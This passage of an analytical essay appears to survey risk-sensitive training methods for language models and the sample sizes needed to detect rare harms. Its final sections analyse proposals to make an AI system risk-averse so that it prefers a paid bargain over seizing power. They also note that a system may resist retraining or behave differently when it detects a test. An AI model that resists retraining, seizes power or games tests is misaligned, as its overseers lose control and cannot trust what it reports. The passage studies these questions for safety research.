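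Zhang and colleagues tested RSA by training a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs of answers labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-R1 judged the model's answers to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. RSA achieved a better combination of helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF or SACPO, the risk-neutral method it builds on. Its harmlessness scores also varied less, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that RSA suppresses rare and severe harms. With 83 prompts, a narrow spread is evidence only about harms that occur in at least a few percent of answers.

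The only numerical safety comparison of the entropic and CVaR versions uses R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model classifies records of conversations as safe or unsafe. The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The published percentages imply 200 unsafe and 214 safe conversations, which gives the following counts.

| Model | Unsafe conversations caught (of 200) | Safe conversations wrongly flagged (of 214) | F1 score |
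|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 128 | 129 | 56.0% |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 143 | 141 | 59.0% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 145 | 136 | 60.3% |
| SACPO | 166 | 165 | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 182 | 148 | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 162 | 109 | 68.8% |

The F1 score combines the share of unsafe conversations caught with the share of flags that are correct. It is a poor guide here because a program that flagged every conversation would score 65.1 percent, higher than every model in the table except the two versions of RSA. Averaging the accuracy on unsafe conversations with the accuracy on safe ones is fairer, and gives 50 percent for flagging everything, 53 for SACPO, 61 for entropic RSA and 65 for CVaR RSA.

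RSA is clearly better than SACPO at this task. The difference between RSA's two versions could be due to chance, given about 200 conversations of each kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the entropic version does well because it optimises average-case performance, but entropic risk does that only when λ is small. The task tests whether a model recognises danger in someone else's conversation, which is a different skill from avoiding a rare harmful answer.

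### Games between a model and its copy

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game in which two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a preference model gives the probability that one answer is better than the other. The goal is to find a policy that no other policy can beat on average, usually with a KL penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average over the opponent's answers with a risk measure, such as entropic risk or CVaR.

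The entropic criterion favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, much as DARC does. Suppose it is applied to an answer's probability of losing to each opposing answer. One answer has an even chance against every opposing answer, while another always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Both have an average probability of losing of 0.5, but at λ = 5 the first has an entropic risk of 0.5 and the second has a risk of 0.86.

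The method does not give extra weight to a model's own rare catastrophes, because it computes a risk for each answer and then averages over the answers the model might write. A catastrophic answer that always loses has a cost of 1 and a risk of 1 at every λ. If the model writes it once in a million times, it adds 0.000001 to the model's score. A merely useless answer that always loses has the same cost, because a preference probability can't exceed 1.

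Horwitz and colleagues describe three other places to apply a risk measure. The first is across groups, such as annotators or categories of harm, where it penalises an answer that does badly in one group even if it does well in the rest. This measure is also applied within each answer, before averaging over the model's own answers. The other two places are across prompts and across pairs of sampled answers. In both, the risk measure applies to errors in fitting the game's solution and leaves the solution for each prompt unchanged.

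A game with two risk-averse players would normally require training two large models. Training one model against itself provably still finds the solution, because entropic risk rises by exactly c when every cost rises by c. The convergence guarantee requires a KL penalty strong enough to offset the distortion that the risk measure introduces.

They also correct for the bias from taking the logarithm of a sample average. A second process estimates this bias from the variance within each batch, and training subtracts it. In a small simulated game with entropic risk and batches of 15, the correction reduced the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The correction would not help with a catastrophe absent from the batch, because an absent outcome adds nothing to the measured variance.

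In the language-model experiments, risk-sensitive training caused no statistically significant drop in the preference win rate. Win rates for safety improved against several opponents and in categories of harm held out from training. These results are good evidence that moderate risk aversion across comparisons need not make a model less helpful. They do not show how such a model compares with an ordinary one on harms that almost never occur.

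### The rarest harm each test could detect

A harm with probability p per output has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 3/p outputs. The table applies this to the test sets, counting one answer per prompt. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and HarmBench has 400 text prompts. The last column gives the highest entropic risk compatible with a test in which no harm appeared, for λ = 20 and a harm with a loss of 1.

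| Test | Outputs | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of appearing | Chance that a one-in-a-million harm appears | Highest entropic risk after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, all test prompts | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Ra-DPO on AlpacaEval | 805 | 0.37% | 0.08% | 0.72 |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 0.04% | 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues, RSA on provocative prompts | 83 | 3.5% | 0.008% | 0.83 |

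The AlpacaEval row is hypothetical because nobody checked those answers for harm. Testing for a one-in-a-million harm takes about three million outputs, which is 600 times as many as in the largest of these tests and 36,000 times as many as in the smallest.

Prompts designed to provoke harm are more informative than these figures imply. If such prompts make up one in 35,000 real queries, and harm occurs only on them, a 3.5 percent rate of harm on those prompts is a rate of one in a million overall. A test with 83 of them could then detect a one-in-a-million harm. This works only if the test prompts represent the dangerous queries that real users send, and it fails for harms that arise from ordinary requests.

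Win rates are far less sensitive to rare failures than counts of harm are. If an answer turns from a win into a loss once in a million times, the win rate changes by 0.000001, and distinguishing that change from chance would take about a trillion independent comparisons. The improvements that Horwitz and colleagues report must therefore come from much more frequent differences between models. Tests of quantiles are limited by sample size, because n outputs give no direct information about quantiles beyond the worst 1/n. A user who applies the method of Wang and colleagues to the worst 1 percent would need other evidence about anything much rarer.

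Besides drawing more samples, researchers could apply the importance-sampling methods described earlier to a risk-averse model and an ordinary one trained on the same data. The comparison would at least show whether training against common harms also reduces rarer ones.

### Rewarding rare successes

With the sign reversed, the same formula gives more weight to rare good outcomes, and researchers such as Jiang and colleagues use it to train models to reason. If one of 16 attempts at a problem is correct and λ = 5, that attempt gets 91 percent of the weight, compared with 6 percent under equal weighting. These successes are much easier to sample than rare catastrophes. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a batch of 16 has about a 15 percent chance of including a success, and training can return to the problem later. A one-in-a-million catastrophe appears in only about one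 such batch in 62,500. Missing a success also does no harm, but a catastrophe that training misses may first occur in deployment.

### Making the model itself risk-averse

All these methods change the developer's objective, but they do not necessarily give the resulting model any particular attitude to gambles. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed making the model itself risk-averse. One reason for this is that a capable system might acquire aims its developers did not intend. If that system is risk-averse, it may choose a modest but certain reward for cooperating over an uncertain attempt to seize power.

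Exponential utility shows how strong this preference could be. Suppose a system values resources w according to

u(w) = 1 − exp(−λw).

This is the utility function behind entropic risk, and it never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. Let the system choose between a certain payment s and a gamble that yields unlimited resources with probability p and nothing otherwise. The payment has utility 1 − exp(−λs) and the gamble has utility p, so the system takes the payment if

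λs > log(1/(1 − p)).

With λ = 0.01 per dollar, a certain $69.32 is better than an even chance of owning everything, and a certain $461 is better than a 99 percent chance of it.

A developer can't safely train a system on gambles over the whole world's resources, so the system would have to learn its attitude to risk from small stakes. But choices at small stakes don't determine how it should choose at large ones. For example, exponential utility at λ = 0.001 and logarithmic utility for a system that already has $1,000 have the same aversion to very small risks. The table shows the certain payment that is as good as an even chance of winning a prize under each.

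| Prize | Exponential utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $48.75 | $48.81 |
| $10,000 | $693 | $2,317 |
| $1 million | $693 | $30,639 |
| $1 billion | $693 | about $1 million |

At a prize of $100, the payments that the exponential and logarithmic systems demand differ by six cents. No realistic set of training choices would reveal that difference, so both would look equally risk-averse in training. At a billion dollars, the payments differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The exponential system accepts $693 instead of taking the risk at any of the larger prizes, whereas the logarithmic system's price keeps rising. A convincing test therefore has to use stakes far larger than any in the training data, and it has to measure the payment the system demands as well as check whether it ever picks the safer option.

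Even then, a system's answers to hypothetical questions may differ from what it does when it has a real opportunity. Its answers may also change if it detects signs of a test, as discussed earlier for estimates of harm.

A very risk-averse assistant would give terrible advice. With λ = 0.001, it would tell a large company to accept $693 in place of an even chance of a million-dollar profit. A natural fix is to make the system averse only to risks to its own resources, while it stays neutral, or follows the user's preferences, when it advises others. Training would then have to teach two attitudes and keep them separate at stakes the developer can't test.

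The argument also assumes that the system trusts the developer to pay. If it expects the developer to keep the promise with probability r, cooperation has utility r(1 − exp(−λs)), which is always below r. A system that expects an attempt to seize power to succeed with probability 0.6, and the promise to be kept with probability 0.5, would make the attempt however large the payment. Raising λ doesn't change this. The developer has to make the promise more credible or the attempt less likely to succeed.

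If a system expects nothing from cooperating and failure would leave it no worse off, it has no reason to refuse even a very poor gamble. A system whose aims have little to do with resources, such as one that wants to prevent its own retraining, may not value the payment at all. If it sees retraining as the greater danger, its risk aversion could favour resistance.
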